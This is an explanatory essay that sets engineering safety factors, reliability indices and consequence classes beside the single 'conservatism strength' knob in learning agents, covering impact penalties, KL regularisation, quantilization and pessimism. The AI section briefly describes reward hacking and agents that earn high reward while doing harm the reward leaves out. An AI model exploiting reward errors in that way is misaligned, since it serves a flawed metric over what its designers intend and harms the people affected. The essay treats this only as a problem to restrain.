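# Engineering safety factors and risk classes as models for scaling an AI agent's caution to the stakes

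## What is a safety factor, and why compare it with an AI agent's caution?

A safety factor is the required ratio of a structure's strength to the load its designers expect it to carry. Engineers use safety factors for bridges, hoists and ropes, and toxicologists use a version of them to set safe doses of chemicals. Similarly, people who build learning agents, computer programs that improve by trial and error, can choose how cautious to make an agent, usually by setting a single number. More caution reduces the agent's performance, much as extra steel adds to the cost of a bridge. Engineers have had far longer to work out when one number suits every case and when it should vary.

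### Load, strength and margin

The load on a structure is the force or weight it has to carry. Its strength is the largest load it can carry before it fails. Failure may mean collapse, a permanent bend, or a crack that grows under repeated use, and engineers often use a separate safety factor for each.

If a rope breaks under 5,000 pounds and has a safety factor of 5, a rigger may hang at most 1,000 pounds from it. Those 1,000 pounds are the working load, and the other 4,000 are a reserve. The US load tables for natural fibre rope slings, which FindLaw reproduces, use a safety factor of 5.

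Margin is the general word for any reserve between normal operation and failure. A safety factor is a margin in the form of a ratio. Other margins are differences, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between two aircraft. (Some writers use "safety margin" only for differences, but the looser usage is common.)

The reserve covers several kinds of trouble. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) lists five: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, an unknown way of failing, and human error. With rope, some of these are mundane. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns riggers in *Natural and Synthetic Fiber Rope Slings* that sunlight and chemicals can weaken a sling, and that some synthetic yarns lose breaking strength after long exposure to temperatures above 60 °C.

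Given enough tests, engineers can describe the scatter of loads and materials with statistics. Mistakes in the theory or the design are harder to deal with. Hansson points out that a calculation can hardly account for the possibility that it is wrong, which is one of his reasons for keeping safety factors even where engineers can calculate probabilities. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) allows for such mistakes by defining the safety factor as the ratio of the highest burden "not believed to cause damage" to the highest burden allowed, so the top number is a belief. If the maker of the rope is mistaken and it really breaks at 2,500 pounds, its true factor is 2.5, regardless of the factor on the label.

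A reserve also has drawbacks when nothing goes wrong, so a larger margin is not always better. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson gives the example of a tree with a large reserve of strength in its stem, which withstands storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller neighbours with smaller reserves.

### Two reasons for a larger margin

Engineers may want a larger margin because they know less about the case, or because failure would have worse consequences. These are different reasons, and a US regulation on cranes that lift workers contains a fairly clear example of each.

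The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the rigging that holds a platform of workers to support five times the intended load. The requirement rises to ten times if the slings are made of rotation-resistant rope, which has layers wound in opposite directions so that it does not spin. Only the rope differs between the two cases, since the workers and the drop beneath them are the same. The requirement probably doubles because this rope can wear on the inside, where an inspector cannot see it, which makes its remaining strength harder to judge. This kind of difficulty is generally called spread, which means how widely a load, a strength or an estimate varies. When the spread is wide, the true value may be far from the expected one, so the margin has to be large enough to cover the difference.

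The same regulation also limits the total load to 50 percent of the crane's rated capacity when the crane lifts people. The crane is just as strong when it lifts a worker as when it lifts a pallet of bricks, and its strength is about as certain, but the loss if it fails is much greater. The stakes are the size of that loss, not its probability.

Toxicologists use safety factors for the same two reasons. In 1954 two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as an allowance for spread, with a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. When the stakes are higher because regulators believe a substance has severe effects in humans, they may use 1,000, 2,000 or even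 5,000, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry.

Better knowledge sometimes calls for a larger safety margin, because new data can raise the estimate of a risk even as they reduce the uncertainty. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) quote toxicologists who say roughly that better knowledge always permits a smaller margin, and they disagree. If new studies showed that humans are far more sensitive to a substance than rats are, the uncertainty would fall, but the factor for the difference between species should rise, perhaps beyond the customary 10.

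The two reasons also call for different remedies. An engineer can narrow the spread by testing more ropes, but testing doesn't change what happens to a worker who falls. Clearing people out from under a load lowers the stakes without reducing uncertainty about the rope. A single factor of 5 doesn't show how much of it covers uncertainty and how much covers consequences. Some building codes separate the two. Clausen and Cantwell describe structural rules in which one component of the factor accounts for uncertainty in measurements or models, and another for the "safety class", the extent to which people will be in or around the structure. Many modern codes also set a target probability of failure, which engineers express as a reliability index.

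### Uniform margins, local margins and risk classes

A uniform margin is one number used for every place, material or case, while engineers set a local margin separately for each one from its own data.

Clausen and Cantwell open with an everyday example of a uniform margin, the rule that a highway driver should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. The rule is the same for a sports car and a loaded van, on a wet road and a dry one. It is easy to remember, and a driver can apply it without taking much attention off the road. Whether a margin is uniform depends on the unit, however. This one is constant in time but grows with speed when measured in distance, from about 42 metres at 50 km/h to about 83 metres at 100 km/h.

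The wire ropes of hoists that carry people on building sites are an example of a local margin. A table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) ties their minimum safety factor to the speed of the rope. The minimum rises from 7.60 at 50 feet per minute to 8.60 at 200 and 10.70 at 600. If regulators instead applied 10.70 at every speed, the slowest hoists would need ropes about 40 percent stronger than the table requires, while applying 7.60 would leave the ropes on the fastest hoists well below the strength it requires.

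A margin can also be local to a whole category. The US tables that give natural fibre slings a factor of 5 have a separate entry for polypropylene slings, which J. J. Keller's *Tables for selected miscellaneous auxiliary gear* lists with a factor of 6, whatever their age or use. A local margin may depend on spread, as the difference between rope materials probably does, on stakes, as the 50 percent limit on cranes does, or on both.

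A risk class, or tier, is a category of products, buildings or activities with its own requirements. The US rules for hoists distinguish material hoists, which carry goods, from personnel hoists, which carry people. A material hoist must display the words "No Riders Allowed", and nobody may ride on it except to inspect or maintain it. A personnel hoist needs at least two or three hoisting ropes, depending on its type, and electric contacts that prevent it from moving with a door open. It must also be inspected at least every three months, and the employer must keep a signed record of the inspection. A higher class can therefore add new kinds of duty as well as raise numerical requirements. Classes are a compromise between uniform and local margins. Every hoist in a class meets the same basic requirements, and the large differences are between classes. Within the personnel class, though, the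 safety factor for the ropes still varies with speed, so a regulator can use classes to account for the stakes and local margins to account for other conditions.

### Learning agents and the strength of their caution

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. In reinforcement learning, which Bista (2026) covers from its foundations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the feedback is a number called the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Such an agent may control a drone or route traffic through a computer network. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) summarises a related way of training large language models. People judge which of two answers is better, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements,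 then train the language model to score well on it.

The reward rarely covers everything the designers care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Such an agent fails when it takes an action that earns a high reward but does harm that the reward leaves out. Researchers have devised several ways to restrain an agent, and four of them are relevant here.

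An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward for changing its surroundings in ways that aren't part of its task, such as breaking a vase in its path. KL regularisation reduces the reward as the agent's behaviour departs from that of a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Quantilization makes the agent pick at random from the top share of the actions a trusted source might take, rather than take the single best action it can find. Pessimism makes the agent judge an action by a low estimate of its reward, and greater uncertainty lowers the estimate further.

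Each method has a conservatism strength, a number that sets how much task performance the agent gives up for caution. For impact penalties, this number is the weight on the penalty. One well-known version, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that its weight stays constant within a given implementation. They also explain that such a number is hard to choose, because an agent with too little conservatism takes unsafe actions and one with too much does hardly anything.

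The other methods also use a single number to set the agent's caution. In the standard form of KL regularisation, described in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), one coefficient both preserves what the reference policy already knows and limits reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward. For quantilization, the number is the share of actions from which the agent picks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this method to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. But it also describes the acceptable level of risk as a knob that a designer can keep turning, with apparently better performance, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) plans for the worst case among a set of possible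 worlds, and a single number determines how large that set is.

The KL weight is not always a single number. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a weight that fell in steps during training did notably better than a constant one, but it varied with the stage of training, not with the situation in which the agent had to act. Some developers use no KL penalty at all. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without one, and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do without correcting the fault. Similarly, a safety factor doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the rope's strength.

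As the three-second rule showed, a single constant can still produce a reserve that varies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a form of pessimism for language models that estimates how uncertain the reward of each answer is and then subtracts a constant multiple of that uncertainty. This margin varies with uncertainty but not with stakes. Two equally uncertain answers get the same deduction, even if one concerns a choice of film and the other a dose of medicine.

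Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had already applied four engineering strategies, including safety reserves, to machine learning. He also separated applications in which safety matters from those in which good average accuracy is enough, in effect creating two risk classes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) then defined the safety reserve. The designer considers how real data might differ from the training data, and limits how much worse the chosen model could be than the best achievable model in the worst of those cases. This limit resembles a safety factor if it is measured as a ratio, or an additive margin if it is measured as a difference.

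Experiments in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) give some reason to doubt that a capable agent will adjust its own caution to the stakes. The experiments raised the penalty for a wrong answer and left the language models free to abstain. At high penalties the models should mostly have abstained, but they kept answering broadly and scored well below what they could have achieved by acting on their own stated confidence. Designers may therefore have to make caution rise with the stakes. A crane operator who lifts a worker instead of bricks must halve the permitted load. An agent with a single conservatism strength makes no such change when it moves from drafting an invitation to approving a payment. Should conservatism strength vary with spread and with stakes, as many engineering margins do?

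## How does the size of a margin follow from the variability of loads and materials?

Once engineers have decided what failure rate they will accept, they can calculate the margin needed for a given variability in loads and materials. For most of the twentieth century, building-code writers chose safety factors by judgement instead.

### One factor on stress

Stress is the force per unit of area inside a material. Under the older method, allowable stress design, a designer calculated the stress from the expected loads and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material yields or breaks. A limit of 60 percent of the yield stress amounts to a safety factor of 5/3. Bruce Ellingwood, who recounts this history in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, calls such a factor a value judgement and adds that nobody knew the corresponding risk of failure.

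Code writers allowed roughly for variability. Timber codes permitted only 20 to 25 percent of the strength of small, flawless specimens, while the US steel code permitted 66 percent of the yield stress in some beams. But designers mostly applied the same fraction whatever the load, and loads differ in variability as much as materials do. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell, National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, 1980) gives two examples of the problems this causes.

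Two concrete roofs, one a heavy slab and the other a thin folded plate, can have the same allowable stress and the same design snow load. An engineer can calculate the weight of concrete closely but can only guess at the worst snowfall. Most of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, which is predictable, so that roof is less likely to fail than the light one, although both have the same safety factor.

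In the other, more alarming example, the weight of a structure presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, and the wind pulls one edge upward with 500, leaving a net pull of 100. The material can withstand a pull of 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20 percent, the upward pull becomes 600 and the net pull reaches 200, the most the material can withstand. Engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this mistake.

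### From a ratio to a probability

Freudenthal (1956) proposed deriving safety factors from the expected variation of loads and strengths, together with the costs involved. His *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) treats the safety factor as a distribution of values, because it is the ratio between strength and load, and both vary. A single figure gives only the middle of that distribution. He concluded that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

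To calculate that probability, an engineer first defines a limit state, the boundary between a structure that does its job and one that has failed. In the simplest case

g = R − S

where R is the strength and S is the effect of the load, in the same units. The structure fails when g is negative. This covers a floor that sags too much as well as one that collapses.

Suppose that R and S are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ_R and μ_S and standard deviations σ_R and σ_S. Then g is normal too. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average value of g and zero:

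β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The failure probability is p = Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A β of 3 corresponds to a little over 1 failure in 1,000, and a β of 3.8 to about 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that p is roughly 10 to the power of −β for β between 1 and 4. He also warns that a failure probability means almost nothing without a period of time. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, set a β of 3.8 over 50 years, or 4.7 over one year, for their middle class of structures. The two requirements are nearly the same because a structure has about 50 times as many chances to fail in 50 years as in one.

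The calculation needs a spread for everything uncertain, including things nobody has measured well. Cornell (1969), in *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, proposed a format that uses only means and coefficients of variation (V, the standard deviation divided by the mean). He also used V for "professional" uncertainties, such as workmanship and simplified analysis. The National Bureau of Standards later did much the same for a common type of steel beam, using 0.10 for the material, 0.05 for the dimensions and 0.06 for errors in the strength formula. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 0.13. The largest therefore contributes most, and halving either of the smaller ones would only reduce the total to about 0.12.

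Early versions of β depended on how the engineer wrote the equation. For one steel beam, β was 3.97 if the engineer compared bending moments and 4.28 if he compared stresses, though the beam and the data were identical. Hasofer and Lind (1974) solved this problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*. Their method rescales each variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. β is then the shortest distance from the origin, where every variable has its average value, to the limit state. That distance is the same however the engineer writes the equation.

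### Two rods with the same safety factor

Strengths and many loads can't be negative, so engineers often describe them with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. Failure then means that ln(R/S) falls below zero, and as long as V is below about 0.3,

β ≈ ln(median strength / median load) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

The numerator is the logarithm of the safety factor and the denominator is the combined spread of strength and load, so the same safety factor provides more protection when the spread is smaller.

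Suppose two rods carry the same load, with V_S = 0.15, and both have a safety factor of 2. One is steel of very even quality, with V_R = 0.05, and the other is timber, with V_R = 0.20. These values are fairly realistic: *Calibration* (Köhler, 2020) lists 0.07 for the yield strength of structural steel and 0.20 for the bending strength of solid timber. For the steel rod, the combined spread is 0.158 and β is about 4.4, which means about 6 failures in a million. For the timber rod, the combined spread is 0.25 and β is about 2.8, which means about 3 failures in a thousand, nearly 500 times the steel rod's failure rate.

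To reach a β of 3.8, the steel rod would need a factor of 1.82 and the timber rod 2.59. The uniform factor of 2 wastes steel and leaves the timber rod too weak.

Real codes contained differences of this kind. The National Bureau of Standards calculated β for members that met the US standards of 1979 and found values from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, although no committee had decided that walls should be so much safer.

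### Which quantity should carry the margin?

A designer can add the margin on either side of the comparison, by assuming a higher load or a lower strength. Sensitivity factors, written α, determine how to divide it:

α_R = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_S²) and α_S = σ_S / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The squares of α_R and α_S add up to 1, and each square is the share of the total variance that comes from strength or load, respectively. For lognormal variables, V replaces σ. A structure has exactly the required β if its strength just equals the load when the strength is α_R·β standard deviations below its mean and the load is α_S·β standard deviations above its mean. Engineers call these the design values. They define the point on the limit state nearest to the average case, which is roughly where failure is most likely.

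For the steel rod, α is 0.32 for strength and 0.95 for load. With β at 3.8, the designer should multiply the median load by 1.72 but divide the median strength by only 1.06. The load has three times the spread of the strength but accounts for nine times as much of the margin on a logarithmic scale, because a larger spread increases both α and the standard deviation that α multiplies. When such a rod fails, the load was probably extraordinary and the steel's strength fairly ordinary. In the timber rod, strength varies more than load, with α at 0.80 for strength and 0.60 for load, so strength accounts for the larger share of the margin.

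For a single rod this division makes no difference, because only the product of the two factors determines how thick the rod must be. It matters when the same factors apply to many designs. If code writers add the margin for uncertain snow to the snow load, a roof that carries mostly its own weight needs little extra material. If they add it to the steel, every steel structure needs extra material, including those that never carry snow. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* accordingly recommends a lower factor on self-weight for materials whose weight varies little, and a slightly higher one for wind and snow.

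### The partial factor for a material

A partial factor is a separate safety factor for one source of uncertainty. Calculating the exact α for each design would require a full reliability analysis, which codes are supposed to spare designers. The Eurocodes therefore fix α at 0.8 for the main strength variable and 0.7 for the main load. Their squares add up to 1.13 instead of 1, and the excess provides some cover for designs whose true α values differ from these.

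With α fixed, the partial factor for a lognormal strength with median m takes three steps. Codes usually start from a characteristic value, a cautious reference value that 95 percent of pieces exceed. It lies 1.645 standard deviations below the middle on the logarithmic scale:

R_k = m · exp(−1.645V)

The design value lies further down, at αβ standard deviations:

R_d = m · exp(−αβV)

The partial factor is the ratio of the two:

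γ = R_k / R_d = exp((αβ − 1.645)V)

With α = 0.8 and β = 3.8, the bracket is about 1.4, so the factor is 1.07 for the steel (V = 0.05) and 1.32 for the timber (V = 0.20). These factors understate the difference in how the code treats the two materials, because the characteristic value already includes part of the margin. In total, the designer may count on 86 percent of the steel's median strength but only 54 percent of the timber's.

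The table compares three ways of setting the margin for the two rods. "Overall factor" means median strength divided by median load.

| Method | Steel rod: overall factor | Steel rod: β | Steel rod: failures per million | Timber rod: overall factor | Timber rod: β | Timber rod: failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of 2 | 2.00 | 4.4 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.8 | 2,800 |
| Partial factors with standard α | 1.74 | 3.5 | 250 | 2.74 | 4.0 | 28 |
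| Exact calculation for each rod | 1.82 | 3.8 | 72 | 2.59 | 3.8 | 72 |

Partial factors reduce the difference in failure probability from nearly 500-fold to about 9-fold, and the designer doesn't have to calculate any probabilities. The steel rod still falls somewhat short of the target because its load dominates more than the standard α of 0.7 allows for.

### How a committee calibrates its factors

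Committees seldom take factors straight from the formula, since one short list has to serve thousands of different structures. They calibrate the list instead.

Code writers begin by choosing representative designs and weighting each by how common it is. The National Bureau of Standards varied the ratio of live load (people and furniture) to dead load (the building's own weight). It gave the most weight to a ratio of 2 for steel and 0.5 for concrete, which is heavier. The Bureau admitted it had no extensive data behind these weights, but it found that the results depended more on the range of ratios than on the exact weights within it.

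The bureau's team set the target reliability by calculating the β that existing codes implied and rounding the values for typical designs: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for those with earthquakes. They wanted the new rules to produce much the same buildings overall, so calibration made safety more consistent but took its general level from past practice. The team did not try to explain why buildings should be less reliable in an earthquake than under snow. They suspected that part of the gap was only apparent, because their calculation left out helpful effects such as the sharing of load between members, and they left the question to the profession. Target levels are still debated, and *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that they are being discussed for the second generation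 of the Eurocodes.

Finally, a computer searches for the factors that bring all the designs as close to the target as possible. In Köhler's version it minimises

Σ w_i (β_i − β_target)²

where β_i is the reliability of design i under the proposed factors and w_i is its weight. The American team instead minimised the squared difference in required strength. Both rules penalise a design that is too safe as heavily as one that is equally far on the unsafe side, though a committee could choose to penalise the unsafe side more.

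Köhler works through the example of a beam that carries an evenly spread weight, with V = 0.15, and a much less predictable load at its middle, with V = 0.40. The spread weight matters more as the beam gets longer. The best single overall factor across all spans was 2.20, which left short beams below the target and long ones above it, with a sum of squared deviations from the target of 1.88. Using three partial factors, one for the material and one for each load, reduced that sum to 0.026. Three factors can also flatten the curve of β against span, while changing a single factor only moves the whole curve up or down.

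A committee may still change the calculated factors. The American calculations gave a factor of about 1.10 on dead load, but the team used 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept so low a number. They also used the same factor, 1.6, for live load and snow to keep the rules simple. Earthquake load got a factor of only 1.5, even though its V is above 1, mainly because its target β was so much lower. Readers therefore can't infer much about spread from a factor in a code unless they also know the target β and the reference value to which the factor applies. The US load standard adopted the new criteria in 1982.

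### Better control earns a smaller factor

Since γ depends on V, a producer who makes a more consistent material can justify a smaller factor. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (Bakeer and Jäger, 2025) treats inspection as a filter that rejects some of the bad batches and so narrows the spread of what reaches the building site. If inspection lowers V by ΔV, γ is divided by exp(1.4ΔV).

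In one example, a masonry wall with a partial factor of 1.5, combined checks on the blocks, mortar and bricklaying lowered the factor to about 1.38, which saves roughly 8 percent of the material. By the formula, this reduction requires V to fall by about 0.06. Nearly all the benefit came from checking the blocks and the workmanship. A 10 percent change in block strength changes the strength of the masonry by almost 6 percent, but the same change in mortar strength changes it by less than 2 percent, so stricter mortar testing has little benefit. The estimate also depends on how the inspector samples. Successive samples from one production run tend to be similar, and an inspector who treats them as independent will overestimate the filtering effect of inspection.

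Inspection can raise the average strength as well as narrow the spread. In the American data, the β of a typical brick wall was 7.4 with inspected workmanship and 4.7 without. V was only slightly lower with inspection, at 0.18 against 0.21, but the average strength was 5.3 times the nominal value, against 3.2 times without. Most of the gain in β therefore came from the higher average strength.

### How far to trust β

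A β of 7.4 corresponds to about 7 failures in 100 trillion, a rate that nobody could check against experience. The National Bureau of Standards called such probabilities "notional" when engineers don't know the exact distributions, and advised using them only to compare designs. Vrouwenvelder similarly treats them as degrees of belief, since there is rarely enough data to read them as frequencies.

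Tests show how a material behaves near its average, but failure depends on very rare loads and very weak pieces, and engineers have to assume the shape of the distribution in these tails. If both quantities in the two-rod example were normal instead of lognormal, with the same V and a ratio of means of 2, the steel rod would fail about 15 times in a billion instead of 6 times in a million. The timber rod would fail about 10 times in a thousand instead of 3. Assuming a normal distribution therefore makes the steel rod look 400 times safer and the timber rod more than three times as dangerous, though engineers could not tell the two shapes apart with a test of ordinary size.

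β also covers only the hazards that someone has put into the calculation. It leaves out those that engineers overlooked or could not have foreseen, as well as gross errors such as a misread drawing. Against these, Vrouwenvelder notes, engineers still rely on other protections, including quality assurance and robust design, which aims to keep local damage from bringing down the whole structure.

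## How much more caution should higher stakes buy?

The American committee took its target reliabilities from existing practice, whereas an economist would derive them by adding margin until the next unit costs more than the losses it prevents. Higher stakes then justify a larger margin, but how much larger depends on how quickly the probability of failure falls as the margin grows.

### The cost-optimal margin

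Let m be the margin (metres of dike, for example), c the cost of one unit of it, H the loss if failure occurs and p(m) the probability of failure. The expected total cost is

c·m + H·p(m)

This is lowest where the last unit of margin costs exactly as much as it saves in expected losses:

c = −H·p′(m)

where p′(m) is the slope of the probability curve. For some hazards each extra unit of margin divides the probability by the same number:

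p(m) = p₀·exp(−m/s)

Here p₀ is the probability of failure with no added margin. The constant s measures the spread of the hazard, and adding s to the margin cuts the probability to 37 percent of what it was. A tail that falls this fast counts as thin. Its slope is −p/s, so the condition becomes c = H·p/s, which gives the optimal failure probability and the optimal margin:

p* = c·s/H

m* = s·ln(H·p₀/(c·s))

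The stakes appear only inside the logarithm. If H rises tenfold, the margin grows by s·ln 10, or 2.3s, however large it was before. The failure probability then falls tenfold, so the expected loss H·p* stays at c·s whatever the stakes. If H·p₀ is already smaller than c·s, the best added margin is zero.

The spread, s, has a much stronger effect because it multiplies the logarithm. When the stakes are high, doubling s nearly doubles the margin. It also doubles the optimal failure probability, because reducing the risk further now costs more. A designer facing a highly variable hazard should therefore build in a larger margin but still accept a higher probability of failure.

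### Van Dantzig and the Dutch dikes

In February 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. A government commission then asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) presents their answer. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But in 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder had shown that the yearly frequencies of high tides at Hook of Holland followed a straight line on logarithmic paper, with no sign of an upper limit. On van Dantzig's version of the line, a flood ten times rarer is 75 centimetres higher.

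In its simplest form, his formula for the optimal heightening X is

X = (1/α)·ln(100·p₀·V·α/(δ·k))

where k is the cost per metre, V is the value of everything behind the dike and δ is the interest rate in percent. (His α is the rate at which the tail falls, not the sensitivity factor of the same name.) This is the formula for m*, with s = 1/α, c = k and H = 100V/δ. The last of these is the sum that would pay for one flood every year for ever, which is the right figure for H when p is a yearly probability.

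TU Delft's *Optimization Example* uses the commission's figures for South Holland: damage of 24.2 billion guilders, a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre of added height, an interest rate of 1.5 percent after subtracting economic growth, and an s of 0.33 metres. The optimal dike is 5.83 metres high, and the sea is expected to exceed it about once in 125,000 years. If the damage were ten times as large, the optimal dike would be only 76 centimetres higher, at an extra cost of about 30 million guilders. Doubling s would make it 3.4 metres higher, an increase that would otherwise require damage some 30,000 times as large.

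Errors in the money figures therefore matter less than errors in the spread. Van Dantzig said he knew most of his constants only roughly, and recalculated the height with the most pessimistic reasonable value of each. He got 6.73 metres but judged that about 6 metres would be safe enough.

The politicians chose a water level that the sea should exceed once in 10,000 years, which on the same curve is about 83 centimetres below the optimum. Half a century later Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, recalculated the case and agreed with van Dantzig that this level seemed too low. (The Netherlands has since changed the basis of its standards.)

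Eijgenraam also found a mistake in the original analysis, which he called "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig accounted for growing wealth behind the dikes when he calculated the first heightening. But his later heightenings only offset the sinking of the land, so each restored the same flood probability. If the potential damage keeps growing, that probability should keep falling. Eijgenraam showed that, under some conditions, the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss between fixed limits. This agrees with the simple formula, in which H·p* doesn't depend on H. If the potential damage grows by 2 percent a year, it rises about 2.7-fold in 50 years, which justifies roughly another 33 centimetres of dike.

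### When the tail is heavy

The logarithm comes from the exponential tail. Some hazards have a heavier one, such as

p(m) = (m₀/m)^a

for margins above some minimum m₀. Doubling the margin now divides the failure probability by 2^a, wherever the designer starts. Setting c = −H·p′(m) gives

m* = (a·H·m₀^a/c)^(1/(a+1))

so the margin grows as a power of the stakes. For a = 2 the power is one third, and tenfold stakes multiply the margin by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. The failure probability falls only 4.6-fold, so the expected loss rises even though the designer has responded optimally.

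The table compares the two tails, with m₀ chosen so that both margins start at 6.9. Margins are in units of s, and losses are multiples of the cost of one such unit.

| Loss | Thin tail: margin | Thin tail: failure probability | Heavy tail (a = 2): margin | Heavy tail (a = 2): failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 290 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 14.9 | 1 in 1,300 |
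| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 32 | 1 in 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 69 | 1 in 29,000 |

A thousandfold increase in the stakes doubles the margin under the thin tail and multiplies it by ten under the heavy one.

US wind maps show a milder version of this contrast. ASCE 7-22, the American standard for loads on buildings, sorts buildings into risk categories by the consequences of failure. It sets design winds with a return period of 1,700 years for Category III and 3,000 years for Category IV, the highest. *Tornado Effects on Buildings*, by Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan, gives the speeds for large buildings in Mayfield, Kentucky, where a tornado wrecked a candle factory in 2021. From Category III to Category IV, the design speed rises from 113 to 118 miles per hour for ordinary storms and from 82 to 101 for tornadoes. Pressure grows with the square of the speed, so the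 same increase in return period raises the design pressure by about 9 percent for ordinary storms but about 52 percent for tornadoes.

It is hard to know which tail applies, because high stakes require designing for events that have rarely or never been observed. Van Dantzig had no reliable tide data from before 1888, yet he was choosing a dike height for a flood expected once in many thousands of years. The highest recorded floods tended to lie above his straight line, possibly because they came from a different type of storm. He pointed out that the formula needs only the line's slope near the chosen height, but that is where the data are scarcest.

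### Consequence classes in the Eurocodes

Few designers calculate an optimum for each structure. Codes usually sort structures into consequence classes and set a reliability target for each. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists the one-year targets in the first generation of the Eurocodes as β = 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. These correspond to about 13, 1.3 and 0.1 failures per million structures a year, so each class is roughly ten times safer than the one below. Under a thin tail, this tenfold step would be optimal if the loss from a failure also rose about tenfold from each class to the next.

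Raising β by 0.5 takes fairly little extra strength, about 8 percent for the steel rod of the previous section and 13 percent for the timber one. The code approximates this with one consequence factor, which multiplies the unfavourable loads by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 depending on the class. An extra 10 percent raises β by 0.6 for the steel rod but by less than 0.4 for the timber one, so one factor for all materials can't produce the target steps in β.

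Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, tested the factors on steel, reinforced concrete and glued timber under a mixture of self-weight and a variable load such as wind. The reliability index, β, differed less between the three classes than their targets did. Within a class, changing the proportion of self-weight to variable load moved β by about as much as the full gap between the lowest and highest classes' targets. A building's nominal class may therefore affect its reliability no more than its mix of loads does.

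The targets have a weak basis. Köhler found no document that explains where the 4.7 target for the middle class came from, and considers it too high to match the results of cost optimisation. *General principles on reliability for structures*, the international standard ISO 2394, recommends 4.2 for a typical structure, which allows about ten times as many failures as 4.7.

Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode*, explains that the second-generation Eurocode EN 1990:2023 adds a class at each end, CC0 and CC4. It leaves the choice of target to national authorities, but the central reference value is still 3.8 over 50 years. For CC0, designers may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes. The consequence factor now appears in the main table of partial factors, which should make it harder to overlook.

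Countries already differ in how they use the factor. Denmark's national annex, Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), applies 1.1 to the highest of the three original classes and 1.0 to the other two. A Danish barn in the lowest class therefore has the same factor as a building in the middle class, despite its lower stakes.

### The cost of safety, and why earthquakes get a lower target

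In the formula p* = c·s/H, the cost of safety matters as much as the stakes, since doubling c has the same effect on the optimum as halving H. Most codes set their targets by consequences alone, but the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of reliability specialists, uses both. The JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives the following yearly targets, with approximate failure probabilities in brackets.

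| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

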